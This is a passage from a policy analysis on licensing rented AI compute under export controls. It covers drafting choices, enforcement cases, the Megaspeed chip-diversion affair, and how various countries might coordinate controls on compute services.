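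The drafter then has to decide what a provider must know. Under section 744.6, the test is whether the provider knows of a weapon or an intelligence agency. A more practical test is whether it knows who the customer is and how much compute the customer is renting. The amount is always on the invoice. For the customer's identity, the law could require specified ownership checks and treat the provider as knowing what they would have shown. This is close to the House bill's idea of negligence, but it lets an honest provider know when it has done enough.

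A dishonest customer could still hide its owners behind a series of companies. The authority may have intelligence that the provider lacks, so it also needs the power to name a customer, even one below the limit. Article 8 and section 744.6 already let authorities notify people individually in this way.

The authority would then consider the computation's purpose when deciding on the application, so the provider would not have to consider it when deciding whether to apply. A supermarket could offer evidence that it wants to forecast bread sales, and the authority could approve the rental with conditions. The applicant would volunteer information about its work to get a licence, whereas the 2024 proposal expected the provider to guess what the computation was for. Some legitimate customers will dislike showing their plans to a foreign government and may stay below the limit or rent elsewhere.

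### What should be exempt?

If a law on compute copied Article 8's exemption for residents of friendly countries, a Chinese laboratory could again rent through a subsidiary in Tokyo. The exemption should therefore also depend on the customer's ultimate parent. The law should also address foreign-owned organisations in China, since the Senate bill covers any organisation "located" there, including a German car maker's factory in Shanghai. Both the American and the European sanctions on Russia have provisions for companies in Russia whose owners are based in the sanctioning jurisdiction, and a drafter could borrow one of them.

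An exemption based on the provider's conduct would be easier to apply than the November rule's exemption for recommender systems. According to JD Supra, BIS's 2024 proposal would have allowed the agency to exempt providers, resellers or customers from the identity checks if they followed security best practices. A licensing law might give a provider with audited customer checks a general licence for ordinary commercial customers and require individual applications only for doubtful ones.

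Such an exemption would favour large companies, which can spread the cost of an audit over thousands of customers. The capacity limit would protect very small companies, because an operator with 500 H100s in total can never supply more than 700. Mid-sized companies would feel the cost most. The Senate bill would at least require the Commerce Secretary to report within a year on reducing compliance costs, protecting applicants' privacy and speeding up licence decisions.

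### Who should apply for the licence?

Under the EU's rules on technical assistance, the provider applies for the licence. The same approach would suit compute, because the company that has the contract with the customer knows the customer's name, payment details and how much compute it rents. A chip seller knows none of this unless it asks. If a reseller has the contract, the reseller should apply, and the operator that supplies the reseller in bulk should have to see the licence before releasing capacity above the limit. The 2024 proposal similarly covered foreign resellers as well as American providers.

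Like an EU brokering authorisation, a compute licence could name the customer and set a quantity, such as up to 1,500 H100s for a year. A licence for each job would be unworkable, since a customer may start dozens in a day. Waiting weeks for a licence would also be impractical for a customer who needs ten chips the same day, but it would be less of a problem for one reserving 1,000 for several months, who usually has to negotiate a contract anyway.

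Giving the provider this responsibility is a weakness if the provider is dishonest. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in South-East Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. A licence requirement on rentals would not stop a provider from shipping its chips elsewhere, so the government would still need controls on the chips and the right to inspect data centres.

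The drafter must also decide which providers the law binds. Jurisdiction can depend on the chips, as it does in both versions of the Remote Access Security Act. The law then covers a Malaysian operator with American chips, which gives the operator a reason to buy non-American ones. In 2025 the National Law Review article predicted that cloud companies in South-East Asia would consider Huawei chips if these would let them serve Chinese customers, who make up the region's largest market. If jurisdiction depends on where the provider is established, as in EU law, a provider cannot escape the law by changing chips, though it might by moving the business abroad. A drafter could also combine territory with nationality, as American sanctions do.

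None of these choices prevents a customer from moving to a cloud that no such law covers. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Secretary to tell Congress how planned regulations might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies, while the House bill mentions only the economy in general. A high capacity limit would reduce the loss of customers because most would never reach it, although the few who did would be among the most valuable.

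### How would a complete text apply?

With these choices made, the requirement itself could be fairly short. This is one possible version:

| Part of the rule | Possible wording | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Giving access to computing on listed chips, or helping to set up, run or tune a job on them | EU sanctions; technical assistance |
| Intermediaries | Arranging such access for someone else | Brokering |
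| Size | Above a set capacity, or any amount if the authority has informed the provider | November rule; technical assistance |
| Customer | Directly or indirectly for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | Sanctions; US chip rules |
| Knowledge | The provider knows this, or would know it from the required checks | US definition of knowledge; 2024 proposal |
| Applicant | The company that has the contract with the customer | Technical assistance |

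If the EU adopted this text and listed China, the provider in case A would need a licence to rent its 2,000 chips to the Chinese laboratory, even with no sign of a military link. In case B, the authority could withdraw the licence on learning about the missile, whether or not a bare rental counts as technical assistance. The agent in case D would need a licence if the capacity in Malaysia exceeded the limit, because she arranges access to the chips, and it would no longer matter that they never move.

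The outcome in Case C depends on the choice of jurisdiction. An EU law tied to where the provider is established would cover neither the American engineers in Singapore nor their employer. A US law tied to American chips would cover the employer too, as long as the employer used those chips and supplied enough capacity. For a small job, the employer would need a licence only once BIS had written to it, but the engineers would still need one under section 744.6 because they know who the model is for.

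## Do controls on services change what people and firms do?

American engineers and toolmakers obeyed the October 2022 restriction on helping Chinese chip factories within days. Many of the factories kept growing anyway, and it is hard to tell how much the restriction set them back. There is much less evidence for rented compute, because renting chips to an ordinary Chinese company seldom needed a licence before November 2026. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and much of the activity in its records looks like rental.

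### What happened at Chinese chip factories after October 2022?

The restriction on US persons took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released it. That day ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered. The American chip-equipment makers KLA and Lam Research pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a chip maker in Wuhan.

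ASML's reaction is the most informative, because its Dutch parent is not a US person and neither were most of its staff. Under this restriction, an American engineer had to stop work on a machine that her Dutch colleague could go on repairing. The personal legal risk to a minority of its employees was enough to make the company change its staffing almost overnight. (ASML also depends on American parts and customers, so it had other reasons to be careful.)

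Lam told investors that the new rules would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and KLA estimated its own loss at $600 million to $900 million. But BIS restricted equipment sales at the same time, so these figures combine lost machine sales with lost visits by engineers and are poor evidence of what the control on people did by itself.

Some of the people affected ran Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies in October 2022. One was Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC. He stayed in his job, and AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national instead of an American. Few engineers would change citizenship to keep a contract, but it is an option for someone whose career is already in China.

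Chinese factories also found replacements. AMEC and its larger rival Naura both roughly doubled their revenue between 2022 and 2024, though state subsidies and the controls on equipment helped them too. Foreign toolmakers kept selling machines for making older chips, which the restriction did not cover, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced an advanced processor for a Huawei phone, largely with foreign machines it already had. With American engineers on call, it might have produced more chips or wasted fewer, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

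The withdrawals are therefore strong evidence that people comply with service controls, but only weak evidence that the customer loses much. Controls on rented compute should affect the customer a little more, because a factory that loses its American engineers still has its machines, while a customer whose provider stops the service immediately loses access to the chips.

### Why do licence counts reveal so little?

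The European Commission has to report every year on authorisations and refusals under the EU's dual-use regulation. Authorised exports are worth tens of billions of euros a year. Authorisations for brokering and technical assistance are few by comparison, and there are at least three possible explanations.

The most obvious reason for the low count is the narrow scope of the rules. Exporting a listed machine tool to India generally requires an authorisation even if the buyer makes tractors, but advising the same buyer requires one only if an authority has warned of a forbidden use. The count would therefore be low even if every engineer in Europe knew the rules and followed them.

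Ignorance probably contributes as well. A large manufacturer has an export control department, but a freelance consultant may never have heard of Article 8.

Supporters of the control would prefer deterrence as the explanation, but it is the hardest one to detect in the figures. Suppose the licensing office writes to an engineer in Munich about a job on a test stand, and she drops it. The control has worked, but she never applied for an authorisation, so her case is not counted among the authorisations or the refusals.

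Better statistics could distinguish between these explanations. If authorities published how many warning letters they sent, many letters followed by few applications would suggest deterrence, while few letters would suggest narrow scope or inactive authorities. If investigators kept finding breaches by people who had never notified anyone, ignorance of the rules would be more likely, although evasion can look much the same.

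Comparing the value of licences would also be misleading, because a week of expert advice costing €10,000 might matter more to a missile programme than a machine worth €1 million.

Licensing figures would be more useful if the amount of compute determined whether a licence was required. Authorities could compare the number of licences with the number of large clusters in their country, and ask an operator with 20,000 chips and no licences who its customers are.

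### What have prosecutors been able to prove?

In September 2021 three former US intelligence and military employees, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled criminal charges over hacking services for the United Arab Emirates. They had worked for an American contractor whose work there was approved by the State Department. They then moved to an Emirati company, where they managed hacking operations for the UAE government's benefit between 2016 and 2019. They helped build systems that could break into a device without its owner clicking on anything.

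Proving knowledge was fairly easy because, according to the Justice Department, their American employer had repeatedly told staff that this work was a defence service and that Americans would need a separate approval to do it for the Emirati company. The three agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them, accept a lifetime ban on US security clearances and limit their future work. In return, prosecutors deferred the charges, so the case was never tested at trial. Gericke was no longer a US citizen by the time of the settlement, but he was still liable for what he had done earlier.

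Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher living in Singapore, received a much harsher punishment for what looks like a smaller service. In April 2019, after the State Department had refused him permission to travel to North Korea, he spoke at a conference in Pyongyang about cryptocurrency and the technology behind it. Prosecutors said he and others had explained how North Korea could use it to launder money and evade sanctions. He later made plans to move cryptocurrency between North and South Korea, knowing this would break the sanctions. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

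Griffith's lawyers argued that everything he had said was already public. The judge refused to dismiss the charge, though a similar argument might succeed under Article 8, which exempts information in the public domain. The difference in punishment also reflects the laws involved and the terms on which each case ended, so it is not a reliable measure of how much harm each service did.

Section 744.6 of the EAR has produced no case of similar prominence, even though a wilful violation of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Prosecutors who find an American helping a foreign weapons programme may have easier charges to bring, such as an illegal export or an unlicensed defence service, and BIS can close minor cases with a warning letter. Most people may also comply, or BIS may rarely detect violations.

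The UAE and Griffith cases both involved named Americans who dealt directly with a foreign government or its contractor and had received explicit warnings. A cloud provider that rents 1,000 chips to a company with an unremarkable name, and never asks what they are for, would be much harder to prosecute, because prosecutors would have to prove its knowledge from warning signs it ignored, which neither case tested.

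### How did the Megaspeed affair unfold?

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million. By then it had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to company accounts cited in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

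The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export control violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation. This chronology comes from the two departments' statement of 16 November 2026, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

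It is also unclear who ran the company. According to press accounts, Huang stepped down as managing director in late 2023 after eight months, but the departments treated her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August.

The New York Times made the investigation public in October 2025. That month, Singapore's police said they were looking into suspected breaches of domestic law, which later turned out to include possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia. Megaspeed denied the allegations and said in a statement of 23 December 2025 that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

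The affair then became a scandal about Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over reports about his relationship with Alice Huang (the two are not related), and the company reinstated him 11 days later. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will refuse applications by default. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

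The listing came about 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's investigation had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. ABC News reported a different explanation from President Trump, who suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Neither account establishes why the listing took so long. But a provider in Singapore could reasonably have concluded that the American response to suspected diversion was slow and would depend partly on diplomacy.

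### What do Megaspeed's contracts show?

On 1 December 2026 Reuters published details of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, with a total recorded value of $13.3 billion. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is not revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carried the details. Some entries seem to record purchases and sales for the same business, with Megaspeed buying equipment from Aivres, a Californian server maker, and selling computing to Apex.

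| Entry | Equipment or capacity | Recorded sum |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase from Aivres | 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million |
| Computing agreement, apparently with Apex | 2,248 computing modules | $445 million |
| Purchase from Aivres, July 2025 | 249 GB300 modules | $804 million |
| Supplementary agreement, apparently with Apex | 44,820 petaflops, due by 28 February 2026 | $1.1 billion |
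| Refundable deposit from Apex, March 2025 | 615 computing modules | $2.12 billion |

The figure of 2,248 appears in both a purchase and a computing agreement. The 44,820 petaflops also match a purchase. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, each capable of about 2.5 petaflops of 16-bit computing, so one rack provides about 180 petaflops and 249 racks provide 44,820. If the "modules" are racks, as their price suggests, Megaspeed appears to have bought particular machines to fill particular orders from Alibaba's subsidiary.

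The deposit is also consistent with this. It was about $3.4 million per module, while the 249 GB300 modules cost about $3.2 million each before extra components. The equipment may not have been identical, but the customer seems to have deposited close to the price of the hardware.

BIS argues that some older deployments already needed a licence because the chips were "for" a Chinese company. Chips that a Singapore company buys to match an Alibaba order, with Alibaba's money, are much closer to being "for" Alibaba than chips in a general pool. But the same pattern weakens the suspicion of smuggling, because a customer that has contracted for computing until 2028 has an obvious use for machines that stay in a Malaysian data centre.

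The quantities are also far above the new threshold of 12 million TPP for rented compute. If each H200 server held the usual eight chips, the 2,248 servers would total about 285 million TPP, or 24 times the threshold. The 249 racks would total about 90 times the threshold. A provider could tell from the quantities alone that such contracts now require a licence, without knowing anything about Alibaba's models.

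### Which parts would have been illegal?

Public discussion of Megaspeed often runs together three different accusations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most serious possibility is that chips were physically sent to China without a licence, which would have been illegal throughout the period. Reuters' records do not show any hardware reaching China, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges as of 24 November. BIS based the Entity List decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. The Straits Times also carried a report that Nvidia's Blackwell technology was in use at a site in China tied to Alice Huang. If accurate, that report would be more direct evidence than any of the contracts, but it would not show how the technology got there.

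The inspections Megaspeed relies on let inspectors count the servers in a building and notice if some are missing, but they learn little about what happened to the equipment before they arrived or about who logs in.

A supplier may have needed a licence to ship chips to Malaysia or Thailand because they were for a Chinese company. The matching orders support this, but the law was disputed, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had obtained the required licences or which deliveries took place.

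The remaining accusation is that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole that the November rule closed. If so, selling that access was generally lawful at the time, unless the provider knew of a weapons or military intelligence use or the chips had arrived illegally. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions, which could be true even if Apex rented every machine in the table.

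Reporting on other companies suggests that such rentals were common. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing in South-East Asia. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a smaller deal, in which Aivres sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecommunications company, and a Shanghai company, INF Tech, arranged to use them. These are only the deals that journalists traced, so they don't provide an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, and counting advance payments as computing would exaggerate the amount.

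### Does the experience carry over to rented compute?

The deterrent effect of service controls carries over to rented compute most strongly for people and companies a government can easily reach. ASML's American engineers stopped work because each of them could face prosecution at home. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records, before any court or agency had found a violation. An American cloud company would probably react the same way to a licence requirement on its services, and so would an American engineer working for a foreign cloud company. Griffith lived in Singapore, but the FBI arrested him when he was in Los Angeles.

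The pressure weakens further along the chain. Nvidia's "no sell" list governed only Nvidia's own sales, and a month later Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded the $804 million order with Aivres. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes fraud and false declarations under its own law. A Singaporean manager therefore has little to fear from a US rule on services, unless the company depends on American staff or chips.

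The customer is the hardest party to influence, because it can change providers and may be difficult to identify. Megaspeed's direct customer, Apex, was easy to identify. Its parent was one of the best-known companies in China, so a rule based on the customer's ultimate parent would have applied from the start. But Reuters could not tell who the end user was, and Megaspeed may not have known either. A rule based on purpose, such as section 744.6, would have required someone to find that out.

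Ownership tests would work less well against a customer that hid behind resellers and split its order among several operators. Each operator's engineers might be willing to obey the law, as ASML's were, but have no reason to think it applied to them.

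## Could several states control compute services together?

A small group of countries that host large data centres could probably control compute services together, especially if the United States made it easier for them to buy chips in return. The international groups that already coordinate export controls are much less promising, because they have agreed on little about services and Russia can block most of what they might add.

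The United States could write its remote access rule alone because most advanced AI chips contain American technology, wherever they end up. A licence requirement on the rental itself binds only providers under the jurisdiction of a state that adopts it. If Japan adopted one, a Chinese customer refused in Osaka could seek the same capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state where data centres have multiplied fastest.

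Separate national laws, even well-drafted ones, would also miss orders split across countries. A single authority can add up reports from four providers that each rent 190 H100s to the same customer. But if the providers are in Germany, Japan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, each authority gets one report about a fairly small customer and can't see the whole order unless the four share their reports.

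### What have the export control groups agreed about services?

Governments coordinate export controls through four informal groups, none of which is based on a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and other dual-use items, including chips. Members agree on lists and guidelines, write them into their own laws and decide licence applications themselves.

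The MTCR annex defines technology as "specific information" needed to develop, produce or use a product. This information may take the form of technical data or technical assistance, such as instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services.

The EU's 2021 Regulation gives almost the same examples as the MTCR, but its definition also includes "any other technical service". Under the MTCR wording, the assistance has to convey information. An engineer who teaches a customer to simulate a rocket motor conveys information, but a provider that only rents out the chips for the simulation does not.

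The commitment is also weak. According to the MTCR, partner countries "exercise restraint" over transfers of listed items and consider them case by case. Other countries may follow the guidelines unilaterally. The regime has no secretariat, so no central body checks what members do.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also counts technical assistance as technology. Under its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*, suppliers "should authorise" a transfer of listed items or related technology only after the recipient's government has given formal assurances. They were written for reactors and enrichment plants, and they fit rented compute no better than the missile rules do.

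Members can go further in their own laws, though. The NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a US government leaflet, explains that each government carries out the guidelines through national regulations. The American regulations include Energy Department rules, known as Part 810, that cover nuclear assistance as well as technology. A member could similarly control compute services without waiting for the others.

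The best precedent for a shared control on services is the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Elements for Effective Legislation on Arms Brokering* (2003), in which member states agreed to "strictly control" arms brokers. A broker who arranges an arms transfer from one third country to another should get a licence from the country where she does the work, whatever her nationality. A country may also require licences for brokering done outside its territory. Members should keep records of licensed brokers, set criminal penalties and share information. They also agreed to report their progress at the group's plenary meetings.

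Each member "should" adopt these measures, but only in ways consistent with its own legislation and practices. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2012) later described the Elements as a basis for decisions members make through national law and policy. A government that ignored the Elements might have to explain itself at a meeting, but no court could make it comply.

The Elements also cover only arms and related military equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement's earlier *Statement of Understanding on Arms Brokerage* mentions sensitive dual-use goods among the group's concerns but endorses regulating only arms brokers. The Elements concern transfers between countries, so they would not cover the agent in case D, who finds capacity for a Chinese company on chips that stay in Malaysia. Their rule on jurisdiction is more useful. Like the Elements, a text on compute could give the main responsibility to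 the country where the provider works and leave each state free to add controls on its own citizens abroad.

### Why Wassenaar is unlikely to agree on more

Wassenaar takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 42 members can block a new text. Russia, a member since the group began in 1996, is already the target of EU and American bans on computing services. It therefore has a reason to refuse a text that would help other countries impose similar bans.

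This problem also affects other technologies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had difficulty agreeing on controls for new technologies. Several of them, including the United States, Britain and some EU countries, then adopted very similar national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, which preserved the benefit of a common text without Wassenaar's formal agreement.

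Even a unanimous decision would leave out much of the rental market, because China, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members. The missile and nuclear groups also work by consensus. The MTCR (2017) lists Russia as a partner, and the nuclear group includes both Russia and China. The Australia Group includes neither, but it covers chemical and biological weapons. It might discuss computing used to design pathogens, but it would have to expand its mandate considerably to cover a car maker's language model.

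### How do Britain, Australia and Japan control services?

Several of these governments already control some services. In case B, an authority tells a cloud provider that a Chinese laboratory is using the provider's chips to design a nuclear-capable missile. It is unclear whether EU law would control this service, partly because the chips would have to be on the EU list. The answer would be different again for a British, Australian or Japanese provider.

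Britain left the EU before the 2021 Regulation, and Article 8 of that Regulation has never applied there outside Northern Ireland. Britain's Export Control Order 2008 restricts technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. Its definition of technical assistance is close to the EU's and includes other technical services, so a British court would face the same argument about whether a bare rental counts. But the assistance can relate to "anything", so nobody would have to show that the chips were on a control list. Britain's version of brokering controls, called trade controls, mostly covers military goods moving between other countries and would rarely affect compute.

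In 2024, Australia amended its Defence Trade Controls Act to make it an offence to provide certain services to foreign persons without a permit. These services include help with designing, producing, repairing or using controlled goods and technology. The offence, enforceable since March 2025, applies only to services related to the military part of Australia's control list, and AI chips are in the dual-use part. It is therefore closer to the American arms rules than to a control on cloud providers.

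An older Australian law, the Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995, would matter more here. It restricts services that a person believes or reasonably suspects may assist a weapons programme, even if the service involves no listed item and transfers no skills. A provider that kept renting chips to the missile designers after receiving the letter would find it hard to deny that the service might assist them.

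Article 25 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires residents to get permission for certain transactions meant to provide controlled technology to a non-resident, and providing technology can include technical guidance and training. A managed training service could qualify if the provider's engineers passed on technical information, but a bare rental probably would not. The article also controls brokering and expressly covers loans of goods as well as sales, which avoids one of the doubts about the EU's word "supply". But the brokering control applies only when goods move between foreign countries, so a Japanese agent could arrange case D without permission.

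| Law | Must the service concern a listed item? | Managed training in case B | Bare rental in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK technical assistance control | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Australian services offence, 2024 | Yes, a military one | Only if it involves a military item | Only if it involves a military item |
| Australian weapons of mass destruction act, 1995 | No | Yes | Probably |
| Japanese technology transactions | Not always, if the purpose is a weapon | Probably, if staff pass on technical information | Probably not |

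These governments are friendly and have similar aims, but they would still disagree about a provider that had been told it was helping to design a missile. None of these controls would apply to case A, where the laboratory has no known military link. Japan and Britain have both used separate powers to ban some professional services for Russia, which suggests that they could also restrict compute services, though they would need a new rule to do so.

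### What would China's draft control?

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. Installing a restricted model overseas would count as an export, but offering foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

China's commerce ministry told journalists that the distinction depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This follows the existing law, which Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* summarises as covering transfers abroad through trade, investment or cooperation.

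Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants to use a restricted Chinese model. The developer needs an export licence to install it on the bank's own servers. If the bank instead sends its questions over the internet to the developer's servers in China, there is no export. The developer might also put the model in a cloud it owns in Malaysia. That would be an export, but the ministry says it could qualify for an automatic licence because the risk is easier to control.

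This is close to BIS's 2009 view that using a machine remotely does not export it. By the same reasoning, a Chinese cloud company could probably rent out AI chips in Shanghai to foreigners without an export licence. The draft covers some of the technology behind such a service. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, mentions chip design and the fast connections inside large clusters. It also reports that the draft uses measures such as two trillion parameters and 10^26 training operations, the figure in America's abandoned Diffusion Rule.

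China does regulate some practical help. Technology for making solar panels often leaves the country as part of a production line, and the ministry says exporters who install, adjust or upgrade such a line must apply for a technology licence. So Beijing can control what engineers do abroad when it wants to protect an industry. It has apparently chosen not to restrict remote access to models because Chinese companies earn money from it.

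The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register certain transfers in advance. The most important part for a shared control on compute is an exception that would give automatic licences for the technology involved to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad. If they equip those centres with Chinese chips, the American rule may not apply, and only the host country could easily require a licence for the service.

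### What do Malaysia and Singapore want?

Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect, having attracted nearly US$100 billion for data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centre and cloud investments came to RM123.5 billion. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the new American restrictions may endanger projects that rely on demand from Chinese AI companies.

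AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. The government wanted companies planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs. This information would help in licensing rentals, but a licensing office would also need to know who the customers are.

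Malaysia already controls the movement of advanced American AI chips, and Johari said it had to make sure that imported chips were for domestic use, not re-export. But he saw no reason to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed. If it had bought GPUs for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". This suggests that he considers chips in a Malaysian data centre to be in domestic use even when the customers are Chinese.

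After the United States announced its rule, Johari said operators should comply with it. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centre services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The Malaysian government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

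By 24 November Malaysia was advising data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that BIS had just put on the Entity List, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The warning had a local target in Speedmatrix, which had operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, according to a New York Times report relayed in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

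The advice is broader than the American listing, which restricts only supplies of items under US jurisdiction. Malaysia gave it without passing a new law, within two weeks of the minister saying he could find no law to use. Such advice works only while operators fear losing their chips, and this advice covers only seven names. Still, it makes a Malaysian control on compute services much easier to imagine than it was at the start of the month.

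Singapore has been more consistent and more guarded. Its ministers said in 2025 that it enforces internationally agreed export controls. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but the ministers said they would not tolerate companies using Singapore to evade those controls by deception. Singapore is not a Wassenaar member, though its control list largely follows the international lists. It might therefore accept a rule negotiated by several governments more readily than an American regulation with the same content.

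### A common definition in national law

In the least ambitious plan, governments would agree on a definition of a compute service and write it into their own laws. They wouldn't need a treaty or Russia's consent, and a country could start before the others were ready. The definition of technical assistance has already spread this way, from the export control groups into the laws of many countries.

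Countries would have to agree on how to measure the size of a service as well as how to define it. If Germany applied a limit of 700 H100s to a customer's peak use and Japan applied it to the monthly average, a customer that needs 2,000 H100s for one week a month would need a licence only in Germany. The governments would also have to agree on how to identify a customer's ultimate parent company and whether to count linked data centres together.

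The states would need a way to exchange reports. Tax authorities already have one for bank accounts. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, banks in more than 100 countries and territories identify foreign account holders, and the governments exchange the details every year. A yearly exchange would be too slow for compute, since a customer could finish a 90-day training job before anyone added up the chips it had rented. A monthly exchange might be fast enough. Cloud companies would object to sending customer names to foreign governments, and some countries would have to change their privacy laws first.

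A common definition also lets each country choose its own list of restricted customers. That makes the definition easier to accept, but a Chinese laboratory could rent compute from a country that adopted it and left China off its list.

### A duty from the UN Security Council

The Security Council could close that gap in theory, because it can bind every state, as it did with Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. But China and Russia can veto its resolutions, and they would not approve a duty to license rentals to Chinese or Russian companies.

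A resolution about terrorists and other private groups would have a better chance. China's commerce ministry justifies part of its draft by citing the danger that such groups could obtain AI tools for writing malicious code. AsiaOne reports that China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September 2026. The two governments might agree that every country should make cloud providers verify large customers and refuse anyone building a biological weapon.

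This would add less than it seems to, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw helping private groups make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A provider that knowingly rented chips to such a group would arguably be breaking those laws. The customer checks would be new and worth having, but the proposal would not affect any of the four cases, in which the customers are a Chinese laboratory, a contractor for Chinese military intelligence and an ordinary company. It would serve a different purpose from the American chip rule.

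### A smaller group of host countries

The most practical option is an agreement among the countries where Chinese companies rent compute, whether or not those countries belong to Wassenaar. A partial precedent is the 2023 decision by Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own controls on chipmaking machines after negotiations with the United States. A handful of governments was enough in that case because very few countries make the machines. Data centres are easier to build elsewhere, so countries that agreed to control compute would always have competitors outside the group.

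Suppose operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, 5,000 in each country, and every country but Indonesia starts to require licences for this. Customers who would rather not apply for a licence then look for another 15,000 chips in Indonesia. Indonesian operators would want to supply them, but under the November rule a seller needs an American licence to send them the chips. By refusing these licences, BIS can limit what a country gains by staying out of the joint controls, as long as Chinese chips are scarcer or less useful than American ones.

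The United States could also drop that licence requirement, which applies to all four of these countries, for any of them that licensed large rentals, inspected its data centres and shared reports. The country would get chips faster, and BIS would get customer information that it now has to collect through chip sellers. The country's own licence would apply throughout its territory, so it would also cover Chinese-owned centres with Chinese chips, which the American rule may miss.

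A host government would have good reasons to refuse. Its own industry would lose customers in order to slow down Chinese AI, a goal that neither Malaysia nor Singapore has endorsed. China could respond by moving its investment to a neighbour or restricting trade. The host would also need officials who could trace a customer's ownership through several countries, and it would get the blame if a licensed customer turned out to work for the Chinese army.

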